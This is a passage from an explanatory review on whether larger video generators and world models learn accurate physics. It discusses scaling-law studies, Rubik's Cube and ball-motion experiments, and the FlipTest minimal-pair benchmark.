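The evidence that this explains the failures of current models is weaker than the argument itself. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact, which would fit V-JEPA's poor results on collisions. But they also suggest simpler explanations, such as the rarity of collisions in the training video and the model's low frame rate. Su and colleagues propose that children learn physics by matching their own movements to what they see. Their model couldn't do this because it was trained on footage that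 recorded what children saw but not how they moved. Their negative result is consistent with the proposal, but they didn't test it by also training a model on the movements.

Zhang and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and their model failed on varied robot video until they trained it to recover the robot's actions. This is good evidence that action data can keep an encoder from ignoring the robot, but it isn't evidence that the model learned causes it would otherwise have missed.

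A defender of scaling can answer that the internet contains many accidental experiments, such as a video of a room like this one in which the bulb has burnt out and the fan either starts or doesn't. More video means more of these cases, which is a real advantage of scale. But the accident helps only if it affects the lamp alone. If a power cut had stopped both the lamp and the fan, the video would look like evidence for the sensor.

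Another reply is that a model may need very little interaction once it has watched enough. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot video, and robots it controlled could still pick up objects in laboratories that were new to the model. Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese video-generation company Shengshu, makes a similar division in Science and Technology Daily's *World Models* (2026). He pictures the data as a pyramid, with internet video at the base and recordings of robots at work at the tip. In his view, internet video supplies common sense, such as that cups don't float upward, and robot recordings supply exact consequences, such as whether a grip will slip. He thinks a model needs both, but robot recordings are scarce because people have to demonstrate each task in motion-capture equipment or let robots learn by trial and error.

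This is an argument that watching video is useful, not that it is enough. Yu Kaicheng, who directs a world-model research centre at Westlake University, made a stronger claim for scaling. He told the same newspaper that today's world models resemble early language models, and that continued scaling will bring a sudden leap in physical AI.

### No explicit record of the scene

The remaining critics want the model to represent the scene itself, including its objects, shapes and physical properties, and not only pictures of it. Wang and colleagues add that a generator that relies on past frames and stores no state does not clearly separate causes. Failures on minimal pairs give this view empirical support, since *The Flip Test* (2026) found that larger scale produced negligible gains on these pairs.

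World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts world models by what they output:

- **Renderers** output observations, in the form of pixels. Text-to-video models and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 belong here.
- **Simulators** output the state, such as the shape and position of every object, in a form that other programs can compute with.
- **Planners** take an observation and a goal, and output actions.

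World Labs considers the simulator the most important of these. A simulator that has the full state of a kitchen can draw it from any angle and calculate what happens if a robot pushes the cup. A renderer produces, in the company's words, "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from a drone but fail when someone tries to drive through it. World Labs' product Marble turns text, pictures or video into a 3D scene with surfaces that a physics engine (a program that calculates motion and contact) can use.

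The classification is useful, but it describes only a model's outputs, and a model that outputs pixels may still represent the kitchen's state internally. World Labs also admits that explicit state has drawbacks. 3D data with physical properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. Generated shapes can look right but have the wrong scale or pass through themselves, which makes the physics engine produce nonsense.

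Wang Zhongyuan, director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), says in Dong Yuqing's interview *In Conversation with BAAI's Wang Zhongyuan* (2026) that video generation is not the same as a world model. He wants models to predict the next physical state, much as language models predict the next token, and to learn through active interaction. For example, the consequences of a bottle falling depend on whether its cap is on. If the camera turns away from a clock for 20 seconds, the clock should have advanced 20 seconds when the camera turns back.

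He also objects that a video generator will readily produce a herd of flying pigs, and worries that a robot with such a model might predict that it could fly too. This is his weakest point, because a person can imagine flying pigs without expecting to see any. A generator that shows them on request is following the prompt, so the better test is whether it shows pigs flying when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

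BAAI is equally critical of the alternatives. In its view, a 3D reconstruction such as Marble's captures geometry but not physical state, and LeCun's models predict changes in visual representations rather than in the physical world. Its own approach combines language and learned visual representations in a single internal space, from which the model can produce different kinds of output. So BAAI wants the model to predict state explicitly, but expects it to learn what the state consists of. It presented its first general model of this kind, Physis-v0.1, in June 2026. Wang showed demonstrations, including one in which a clock kept the right time, but he said the model was at a very early stage and compared the field to deep learning in 2012.

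Other groups build the physics in directly. The system Fysiverse, which *Science and Technology Daily* also describes, uses a physics engine to calculate what will happen, then a generative model to render it. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, adding a set of slots to existing video generators and training them to hold a prediction of how the scene will develop, which the rest of the network can use while generating the frames. On the benchmark Physics-IQ Verified, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 9.9 points when the model started from an image and by 8.7 points when it started from video. This is the most direct evidence here that a separate place for the scene's state helps, but it doesn't show that a much larger generator without the slots would fail to catch up.

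Supporters of scaling expect it to catch up, and the history of their field supports them. Vincent Sitzmann, in an article that MIT CSAIL quotes, says that world models "skirt all conventional intermediate representations", including 3D reconstruction, and solve a more general problem than the specialised systems did. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Genie 3's scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, although the model was given no explicit 3D representation. It calls this consistency emergent, and considers the scenes more dynamic and richer than those made by methods that rely on such a representation. An explicit state can also leave things out, as a list of solid objects and their positions would leave out spilled milk. World Labs acknowledges that simulating solids, liquids and cloth together still takes a very large amount of computation.

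World Labs is also relying on scale, although its Atlas model can output explicit 3D scenes. The company says each increase in training compute during Atlas's development brought new capabilities, and it expects larger versions to continue the trend.

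## Whether lower prediction error brings more accurate physics

Larger models trained on more video generally reach a lower prediction loss. The scaling hypothesis also requires their videos to become more physically accurate. Comparing Veo 2 with Veo 3 can't show that scale has this effect, because Google may have changed more than the size. To isolate scale, researchers have to train a family of models themselves and vary the number of parameters, the amount of video or the length of training while keeping everything else the same. They then measure physical accuracy separately from the loss.

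Changing only a model's size is hard. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may suit a small network but make a large one unstable. Besnier and colleagues had to cut the rate tenfold about a quarter of the way through training their largest driving model. Keeping the rate fixed may put the large model at a disadvantage, but if researchers adjust it, size is no longer the only difference between the models. Training a family of models is also expensive, so the controlled studies have narrow subjects, such as driving footage, one video game or a toy puzzle.

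### Driving video: a good law for the loss

Besnier and colleagues made more than 200 training runs with models of eleven sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on 5,500 hours of driving video. They fitted their formula, L = L₀ + A·x^(−α), separately for model size, training exposure and compute.

| What grows | Exponent α | Effect of a tenfold increase on the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
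| Model size | 0.2125 | Falls by 39% |
| Training exposure | About 0.74 | Falls by 82% |
| Compute | 0.154 | Falls by 30% |

The exponent for exposure applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so it overstates the benefit of longer training. After 10 million clips, the 1.1-billion-parameter model was only about 0.005 above its floor of 0.078. Training it for ten times as long would lower its total loss by roughly 5 percent. Only a larger model lowers the floor, so the best use of additional compute still includes adding parameters.

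The researchers then tested the law on a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. Before training it, they predicted a loss of 0.0753 for a run of about 17 PF-days. The model reached 0.0781 after a run about a fifth longer, an error of 3.6 percent. The law predicted the loss well, but it was less accurate about the improvement over the 1.1-billion-parameter model. That model had a loss of 0.0828, so the law predicted a fall of 0.0075. The actual fall was 0.0047, about 63 percent of the prediction. Besnier and colleagues think the change of learning rate probably explains the gap.

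The amount of distinct footage had surprisingly little effect on the loss. A 135-million-parameter model that saw 12.5 million clips, counting repeats, had a loss of 0.0939 when it trained on all 5,500 hours and 0.0980 when it trained on 55 hours, with each clip repeated about 200 times. This is useful to a company with little footage. It may also show that the average loss is insensitive to rare events, since 55 hours of driving can't contain many near-collisions.

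There is little evidence on physics. The main scores were Fréchet distances, which compare the statistics of generated and real footage using a separate network's representations. One of these fell from 26.9 for a 20-million-parameter model to 4.9 for the largest, so the frames looked much more like real driving. The closest thing to a physical measurement was the average distance between the camera car's paths in the real and generated clips. When the models received only the first frame, this error was 4.90 metres at 1.1 billion parameters and 4.02 metres at 9 billion. But much of that error isn't a failure of physics, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the car is going or where the driver means to turn. After further training in which the models also received the intended path, the two models' errors were nearly equal, at 3.92 and 3.84 metres.

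### A video game with a record of the true state

Researchers can log the exact position of every object in a video game, which they can't do with dashboard footage. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to study models of Rocket League, a game in which cars knock a large ball into goals. The models generate all four players' views of a match from the players' key presses. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe.

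A probe trained to read the ball's position from a model's internal activations became more accurate with every increase in model size, its error falling from 2,130 game units to 1,448. This is the clearest favourable result from a controlled comparison of video generators, because it concerns an object's position rather than how the picture looks. The improvement is modest, however, since the error fell by only 32 percent for 50 times the parameters. If the trend were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1, and halving the error would take roughly a thousand times the parameters. The largest fall in error came between 100 and 300 million parameters, and image quality barely differed between the two largest models.

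Some of the improvement may come from the probe, because larger networks usually have more activations and so give it more inputs. *MIRA* also describes the probe as linear in one place and as a three-layer network in another, and a three-layer probe could do more of the calculation itself than a linear one.

A second measurement shows that a model can improve even when its image quality does not. Hu and colleagues trained a detector to recognise from video alone which keys a player was pressing. They compared its score on generated video with its score on real clips that had passed through the model's encoder and decoder. As training continued, the models kept getting better at following the controls long after image quality had stopped improving. The same gap appeared when the researchers kept compute fixed and added more distinct footage, which improved control-following but not the image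 scores.

The model gets even some simple physics wrong. A stationary ball that nobody touches should stay where it is, but in the generated matches it tends to gain speed and roll toward a goal. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training matches, in which the ball is almost never still. Because such cases are rare, getting them wrong barely raises the model's average loss.

### Turning the loss into a physics test

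An average loss says little about physics, but the difference in loss between two carefully matched videos can say more. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, built a test on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. A graphics program renders a possible event, such as a ball dropping and bouncing, and an impossible version in which the ball bounces higher than the point it fell from. The objects, lighting and camera are the same in both.
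2. The test adds the same random noise to both videos.
3. The model estimates the noise in each, and the test records its squared error, averaged over ten noise levels.
4. If the error on the impossible video is no higher than on the possible one, the model has made a mistake.

A diffusion model's error on a video is a rough guide to how improbable the video is under that model, so a model that has learned how balls bounce should have a higher error on the impossible bounce than on the possible one. The score is the percentage of pairs where the model instead has a higher error on the possible video, so guessing gives 50 percent and lower is better. The method resembles the "surprise" test that Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA, but it works on ordinary video generators.

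Yuan and colleagues tested 12 video generators on 12 kinds of event, including collisions, swinging pendulums, waving cloth, pouring water and shadows. Error rates ranged from 60.8 percent for AnimateDiff, an early model, to 43.6 percent for Hunyuan T2V. They tended to fall with model size and, more weakly, with the amount of training data.

This supports scaling less than it seems to, because the 12 generators differ in much more than size. The largest are mostly newer, use a different kind of network and process more frames at once. AnimateDiff handled 16 frames and Hunyuan T2V 61, and Yuan and colleagues found that giving a model more frames usually reduced its mistakes. Comparisons within one family of models are more informative:

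| Model | Parameters | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 48.0% |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | 43.8% |
| CogVideoX | 2 billion | 48.2% |
| CogVideoX | 5 billion | 49.8% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 5 billion | 43.8% |

The larger Wan model did better overall, although it did worse on the dropped ball (56.7 percent mistakes, against 53.3 percent for the smaller model). The larger CogVideoX did slightly worse than the smaller one. A new version of CogVideoX with the same number of parameters improved by 6 points, more than Wan gained from a tenfold increase in size.

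The ranking also changes with the test. Yuan and colleagues used their method to test nine of the generators on IntPhys, the benchmark on which V-JEPA scored 98 percent. Hunyuan T2V was again the best, with 69.5 percent of pairs right. But AnimateDiff, which came last on the main test, came third. The 14-billion-parameter Wan model scored 49.2 percent, no better than guessing.

Some scores are so far above 50 percent that ignorance of physics can't be the whole explanation. Both original CogVideoX models preferred the impossible video in 81 percent of the waving-cloth pairs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an impossible event can be visually simpler than a possible one. For example, a flag may be easier to predict if part of it suddenly freezes than if all of it keeps rippling. The method controls for appearance but not for how complicated the motion is. Even so, its ranking of the models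 agreed moderately with human ratings of how physical their videos looked (rank correlation 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### The Rubik's Cube experiment

The most direct test of whether lower loss brings accuracy comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*. They trained video generators from scratch to show a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube going through nine turns. The model receives a picture of the solved cube and a list of the turns. The camera shows three of the six faces, so 12 of the 24 coloured stickers are visible at any time. A sticker can turn out of view and come back several moves later in a different place, so the model has to keep track of hidden stickers to show them correctly when they return.

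The task avoids several problems with testing on natural video. The starting position and the turns determine every later colour, so a program can check each frame exactly, without a human or AI judge. Training video is practically unlimited, and none of the 100 test sequences occurs in the training set. The researchers also confirmed that compressing and decompressing the video preserves every sticker colour in the test, so the encoder can't be the cause of wrong colours.

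They trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos, using each video once. A frame at the end of a turn counts as correct only if all 12 visible stickers are right. They also compared joint generation, which produces all the frames together, with autoregressive generation. After training on a million videos, the best autoregressive model of about 95 million parameters got 37.2 percent of frames right, while the best joint model of the same size got 0.8 percent. The results below are for autoregressive models.

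#### Lower loss, worse cubes

With about 0.1 PF-days of compute, the 70-million-parameter model got 44.6 percent of frames right and the 1-billion-parameter model got 0.3 percent. The larger model did worse because it processed far fewer videos for the same compute. With more training the order reversed, and the largest model reached 83.7 percent at 3.14 PF-days, the best result of the study.

The models' losses did not show how much their accuracy differed. After training on the same 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model but got only 3.67 percent of frames right, compared with 41.00 percent for the smaller model. Two other models, each with about 95 million parameters and trained on the same million videos, differed only in shape. The one with fewer, wider layers had a loss just 1 percent lower, but it got 37.2 percent of frames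 right, compared with 24.3 percent for the other. Within a single training run, however, accuracy generally rose as the loss fell.

Guo and colleagues chose their learning rate in trials with a 35-million-parameter model and used it for every size, which may have slowed the largest one. But poor tuning can't explain why a model with a lower loss draws less accurate cubes. The reason is probably that the loss averages over noise levels. At low noise levels the sticker colours are already visible, so a model can lower its error just by improving the cube's appearance. Appearance did come first in training. A 270-million-parameter model drew a convincing cube after 0.034 PF-days, but in the example shown, it needed 17 times as much compute to get all the colours right after four turns.

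Larger models did win when they had enough video. These are the results after 5 million videos:

| Parameters | Frames with all visible stickers right |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 33.9% |
| 30 million | 42.2% |
| 70 million | 52.6% |
| 120 million | 48.1% |
| 270 million | 63.6% |
| 550 million | 64.6% |
| 1 billion | 71.0% |

Most of the correct frames come early in the sequence, before errors build up. After the ninth turn, the largest model was right in only 10 of the 100 sequences.

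More video alone brought diminishing returns for the smaller models. Training the 120-million-parameter model on 8 million videos instead of 5 million raised its accuracy from 48.11 to 49.33 percent, a difference of 11 frames out of 900. The largest model was still improving quickly after 5 million videos, rising from 71.0 percent at that point to 83.7 percent later in its run. Data and model size therefore have to increase together, as the driving study also found.

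#### Where the difficulty lies

The puzzle itself is easy for a neural network. Guo and colleagues trained transformers with only 2.8 million parameters on lists of sticker colours instead of video. These models still received only the colours of the 12 visible stickers, and they had to follow 20 turns, compared with nine for the video models. The better one gave the correct colours after the last turn in 99.86 percent of test sequences. Training it took about 0.0004 PF-days, several thousand times less compute than the best video model.

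Hidden stickers account for much of the difficulty. When the researchers showed all six faces to a 270-million-parameter model, its accuracy rose from 34.7 to 93.4 percent, even though it had to get 24 stickers right instead of 12. In a test of a similar model, the ninth turn moved the correct face in the correct direction in 80.6 percent of videos, but the colours were all correct in only 0.3 percent.

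The researchers then trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the state, meaning the colours of all 24 stickers, before generating each frame. The model based these predictions on the list of turns and the video so far, and used them as an extra input. The simulator supplied the true colours as training targets, but during testing the model had only its own predictions. With the same 3 million videos, accuracy rose from 31.1 to 67.3 percent. A plain video model needed 550 million parameters and 30 times as much compute to match that accuracy.

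This strongly supports the critics who want an explicit record of the scene, at least on efficiency. It doesn't show that plain video prediction can't learn the task, because the larger models were learning it. The improvement also depended on knowing exactly which facts mattered and having the right answer for each. Nobody has such labels for ordinary internet video, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their handmade list of labels may not carry over to other tasks.

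### How much compute would 98 percent take?

The best cube model still got 16.3 percent of frames wrong. For a planner that relies on the predictions, a more useful target might be 2 percent. If the error follows a power law in compute with exponent b, then cutting it by a factor of k takes k^(1/b) times the compute. Here k is 16.3 ÷ 2, or 8.15:

- If b = 1, it takes about 8 times the compute, or 26 PF-days.
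- If b = 0.5, it takes 8.15², or about 66 times the compute, which is 209 PF-days.

These two exponents are only illustrations. To estimate the actual exponent, Guo and colleagues ordered the successive accuracy records by compute, divided them into thirds, and fitted separate curves to the middle and final thirds.

| Fitted to | Exponent for frame error | Compute for 98% of frames right | Compute for 98% of whole sequences right |
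|---|---|---|---|
| Middle third | 0.218 | 423,000 PF-days | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ PF-days |
| Final third | 1.055 | 23.6 PF-days | 249 PF-days |

The two estimates for frames differ by a factor of about 18,000. Under the researchers' hardware assumptions, the smaller is about 1,100 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor and the larger is about 20 million hours. The researchers describe these figures as illustrations, not training budgets.

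There is some reason to prefer the lower estimate. At 3.14 PF-days, the actual error was 16.3 percent, below the 26 percent given by the curve from the middle third. But the steep final stretch may reflect a burst of progress by the largest models, which could level off as the smaller ones did. Neither curve allows for an error that more compute can't remove. For the models that generate all the frames together, the later records gave the more pessimistic forecast, by a factor of about 10 million. Loss follows a smooth enough curve for Besnier and colleagues to forecast it to within a few percent, but accuracy on the cube improved in bursts, and two stretches of the same experiment gave incompatible forecasts.

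### When lower error helps a robot

The best evidence that lower error can bring useful accuracy comes from latent prediction. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters to predict how a robot's actions change a scene. All the models used the same frozen encoder, so their errors were in the same units. The error followed a power law whose exponent itself changes slowly with compute:

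L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is compute, E is the floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. In more than 50,000 trials, most useful abilities improved together. Models with lower error planned better, and success on a real robot arm tended to rise with model size. Some skills appeared only at larger sizes. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. Only models trained with more than about 116 PF-days of compute could solve the simulated tasks that required moving objects in several stages.

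*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) found almost the opposite in much smaller latent models. In a block-pushing task, one extra pass through the training data cut prediction error by 32 percent and raised planning success by 4.4 points. Over the next four passes, the error kept falling but planning success didn't improve, and the correlation between the two was −0.010. In a simple navigation task, cutting the error by 93 percent didn't detectably improve planning.

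The two results are compatible, because a large fall in error can matter even if a further small one doesn't. Zholus and colleagues compared models that differed several-hundredfold in size, while the near-zero correlation comes from checkpoints of one model whose errors differed by about 15 percent. Cheung and He's planning test also couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The benefit of better prediction also depends on the task, since a robot that already predicts well enough to cross a room gains nothing from predicting better. Similarly, in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), more data improved predictions on natural video but had no significant effect on robot planning, perhaps because the planning tasks needed only simple actions.

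Comparing losses is even riskier when each model learns its own encoder. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), four small models had low prediction errors because they encoded different states as nearly the same vector. Copying the current vector predicted the next one at least as well as the models did.

A video model can learn a physical effect even if the effect contributes little to the loss. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) describes six video generators trained with only the ordinary flow-matching loss to show a hanging object during an earthquake. Their videos obeyed a nonlinear law of motion in cases the models hadn't trained on, although the terms of that law accounted for just 0.74 percent of the object's squared displacement in the training data. But the same models failed to make the object swing when they started from a single frame.

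A falling loss is therefore good evidence that training is working, and developers can use it to predict the loss of a larger model in the same family. It may also track what a robot can do, across a wide enough range of model sizes. But it is a poor way to choose between two models with similar losses, and on the cube, the model with the lower loss was sometimes far less accurate. Developers also can't use loss to work out how much compute will make errors rare, because the parts of a video that matter most for physics may contribute only a tiny share of it. They have to measure accuracy directly, including on unfamiliar cases, since most of these tests used scenes much like the training video.

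## Whether models learn what decides an outcome or repeat familiar ones

A model that only repeats what usually happens can still predict familiar scenes accurately. So researchers test models on scenes outside the range of their training videos, or on minimal pairs, which are pairs of scenes where a small change reverses the outcome.

### Balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran the first systematic experiment on this question. They used a two-dimensional simulator to make videos of coloured balls on a plain background. Each video shows one ball moving at a constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it falls under gravity. Because the researchers made every video, they knew exactly which ball sizes and speeds were in the training data, which outsiders can't know about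 a commercial generator.

They trained latent video diffusion models with 22.5 million, 89.5 million and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each kind of motion. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. A program then found each ball in the generated frames and calculated its velocity. The error is the average difference from the simulator's velocity:

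e = (1 / (N·|T|)) · Σ |v − v̂|

Here v is the velocity in the generated video, v̂ is the true velocity, N is the number of balls and |T| is the number of frames in which the balls are fully in view. When the program measured the simulator's own videos, the error was 0.010, which is about the best a model could score. These are some of the results for a single ball at constant speed:

| Parameters | Training videos | Test speeds and sizes | Error |
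|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 million | 30,000 | Inside the training range | 0.022 |
| 310 million | 3 million | Inside | 0.012 |
| 89.5 million | 30,000 | Outside | 0.433 |
| 89.5 million | 300,000 | Outside | 0.328 |
| 89.5 million | 3 million | Outside | 0.358 |
| 310 million | 3 million | Outside | 0.427 |

Scaling worked almost perfectly within the training range, but the 310-million-parameter model's error was about 36 times higher outside it. Neither more video nor more parameters consistently reduced that error. A 456-million-parameter model did no better, and training for three times as long made little difference.

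These models are small by current standards, and their training videos show little besides balls. Internet video shows objects moving at nearly every everyday speed, so fewer scenes will fall outside the range of a generator trained on it. The generator's accuracy depends more on how well it handles cases between its training examples.

### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues tested this by training a model on videos of slow balls, with speeds from 1.0 to 1.25, and fast balls, with speeds from 3.75 to 4.0, but none in between. When the opening frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training videos, violating the law of inertia. Narrowing the gap fixed most of these errors, as did adding back some of the missing speeds while keeping the total number of videos the same. In the collision videos, the model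 was accurate for unseen pairs of velocities as long as training cases surrounded them.

In another test, the training balls moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and the test balls at 1.0 to 2.5. A model trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls go faster. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned around and went left. They call this "case-based" behaviour, because the model seems to imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. But similarity can't depend on velocity alone, because a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5.

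To find out which features the models match on, Kang and colleagues tested the features in pairs. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape right after those frames, so blue balls became squares and red squares became balls. A model trained on small red balls and large blue ones kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 tests. Tests of all six pairs ranked the features in the order colour, size, velocity, shape. When two features conflict, a model keeps the higher-ranked one and changes the other. The researchers think this may be why video generators often fail to preserve an object's shape.

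However, as with the planetary orbits, more than one rule fitted the training data, since "red things are round" and "things keep their shape" were both true of every video. The experiment shows which rule this kind of network follows when it is trained only on these objects, and more varied video might change the result.

Later experiments suggest that models also learn patterns that extend slightly beyond their training data, so copying is only part of the explanation. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators to draw simple shapes of a requested size, position or angle (*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*). Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could usually draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels, but they failed at 27 pixels and above. Even when they failed, their circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest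 training example was, except at a radius of 1 pixel.

Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on images of arrows rotated between 45 and 315 degrees, changing only the random seed. Four drew the missing angles accurately, with average errors below 2 degrees. Three had errors of 8 to 15 degrees, and the other three failed badly near 0 degrees, the angle furthest from the training range. So models of the same size can learn different rules from the same images, which makes the results harder to explain by the amount of data or the size of the model.

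Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not detectably improve accuracy outside the training range, and a larger network gave no consistent gain. Changing how the requested size entered the network had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on out-of-range sizes from 7.1 to 51.5 percent.

In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the copying explanation on three existing video generators. They requested videos with a particular physical value, such as a strength of gravity, and used a program to calculate the actual value from the motion in each video. The results fitted neither of two explanations. If a model copies the nearest familiar case, requests beyond the usual range should all give the value at the edge of that range. If it falls back on one default, such as Earth's gravity, the results should drift toward that default.

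In CogVideoX, the strength of gravity depended on the random seed that set the starting noise and hardly at all on the request. DynamiCrafter, another of the three, showed balls bouncing with almost no loss of energy, whatever bounciness the researchers requested, although the program could measure motion in only a quarter of its videos. Both generators are fairly small, and the plain test scenes looked unlike most of their training video. CogVideoX also received the request as text, so it may have failed because it doesn't connect words such as "on the Moon" with a strength of gravity. Even so, a generator can ignore the quantity that decides the outcome altogether, which is a more basic failure than copying the wrong example.

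### New combinations of familiar parts

Scale clearly helped in another experiment by Kang and colleagues, which used PHYRE, a simulator where balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four other objects chosen from eight types, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing and trained models on up to 60, with 100,000 videos of each. People counted how many of the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

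| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

Tests of new combinations may be more relevant to everyday scenes than the out-of-range tests, because most new kitchens contain familiar objects in new arrangements. More data and a larger model both helped. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the improvement from more combinations. In simpler tests, models also combined events across time. After training on separate videos of two balls colliding and of a ball bouncing off a wall, a model correctly showed a collision followed by a bounce.

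The number of videos and the number of combinations increased together, so the table doesn't show which mattered. Kang and colleagues think the combinations did. Sethi and colleagues varied the two separately in their image experiments, and models did better when they saw many combinations with few examples of each than when they saw few combinations with many examples. More video should therefore help if it shows objects interacting in new ways, but more clips of the same interactions may add very little.

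The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of object types. With eight types, Kang and colleagues could train a model on 60 of the 70 possible combinations of four. With 1,000 types, there would be more than 41 billion combinations, and no collection of video could cover a similar share. A model would have to do well after seeing only a tiny fraction of them, but the model trained on six of the 70 got two-thirds of the combinations it hadn't seen wrong.

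Some video models can solve larger puzzles than those they were trained on. *ViDecide* (2026) tested models on Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares, and FlowFree, in which the player joins coloured dots with paths. The training puzzles had at most three boxes in Sokoban and boards no larger than 8×8 in FlowFree, while the test puzzles had four or five boxes and 9×9 boards. Models that generated video frame by frame solved 32 to 51 percent of the test puzzles, and further training that used the models' own videos raised this to between 38 and 74 percent. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none. The FlowFree solutions were longer than any training video, but the frame-by-frame model stopped as soon as it had solved the board.

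This is good evidence that video models can do more than repeat what they have seen. The result depended on the order in which a model generated its frames, so it also favours a change of method. A larger puzzle still consists of familiar pieces that obey familiar rules, so it is more like a new combination in PHYRE than a ball moving at an unfamiliar speed.

Models can still fail on new combinations when their training video is one-sided. In *AnyGoal* (2026), models learned from expert demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block, then had to predict what happens when the goal is to avoid the block. Each position and movement was familiar on its own, but the combinations were rare in the demonstrations, and the models predicted them badly.

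How much a model's predictions worsen in unfamiliar cases also depends on the material. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a video model that receives actions as input. Outside its training range, the model's error rose by only 1 percent when it predicted a pushed cube but more than doubled when it predicted moving cloth. Extra training can fix a particular weakness. *PISA Experiments* used a fairly small number of simulated videos to teach existing video generators to make objects fall, but it also found clear limits on how far the skill carried over.

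### FlipTest: small changes that reverse the outcome

Researchers can't tell what range of situations most large video generators were trained on, because the companies that make them do not publish the training video. *The Flip Test*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of California, Berkeley, avoids this problem by using minimal pairs, which are nearly identical scenes that should end differently. Benchmarks such as Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, score each scene separately, so they do not directly check whether a model shows the same convincing event for both scenes in such a pair.

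The new benchmark, FlipTest, defines a margin m(s) for each scene s, which is the signed distance from the point where the outcome changes. For a box on a desk, it is how far the box's centre of mass lies past the edge. The outcome is

y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that the box falls. The margin is slightly negative in one picture of a pair and slightly positive in the other. Other pairs involve a ball that is just too wide or just narrow enough for a pipe, a seesaw with one weight slightly closer to the middle, or a row of dominoes with a gap.

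Half of the 300 pairs come from a physics simulator, and the other half are described as real. Of the 300 pictures in the 150 "real" pairs, only 59 come from footage of events that the researchers filmed. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, so the outcome each one shows was determined by how the researchers made it.

The model generates one video from a starting picture and a prompt that names both possible outcomes without saying which will happen. Two vision-language models then identify which outcome the video shows. A pair of pictures counts as solved only if both identify the correct outcome for each picture, and unclear videos count as wrong. Guessing with equal odds would solve 25 percent of the pairs. Giving the same answer every time would solve none, because the two pictures in a pair have different correct outcomes.

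| Model | Simulated pairs solved | Real pairs solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 5.3% | 31.3% | 18.3% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 3.3% | 25.3% | 14.3% |
| Wan2.2 | 3.3% | 24.7% | 14.0% |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 5.3% | 22.7% | 14.0% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 5.3% | 22.0% | 13.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 5.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 3.3% | 17.3% | 10.3% |
| VPP2 | 1.3% | 14.7% | 8.0% |
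| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| LingBot-Video | 2.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 2.0% | 9.3% | 5.7% |

Some of the differences the models missed were not especially small. In one simulated pair, the centre of mass of a 20-centimetre box was 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture and 2.9 centimetres past it in the other. None of the 11 models solved this or any other simulated box pair.

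#### Does the scoring explain the low results?

The strict scoring lowers the results, but not by enough to explain them. Adding up the results of all 11 models gives 1,650 attempts at each kind of pair:

| Result | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 60 | 307 |
| Same outcome for both pictures | 857 | 912 |
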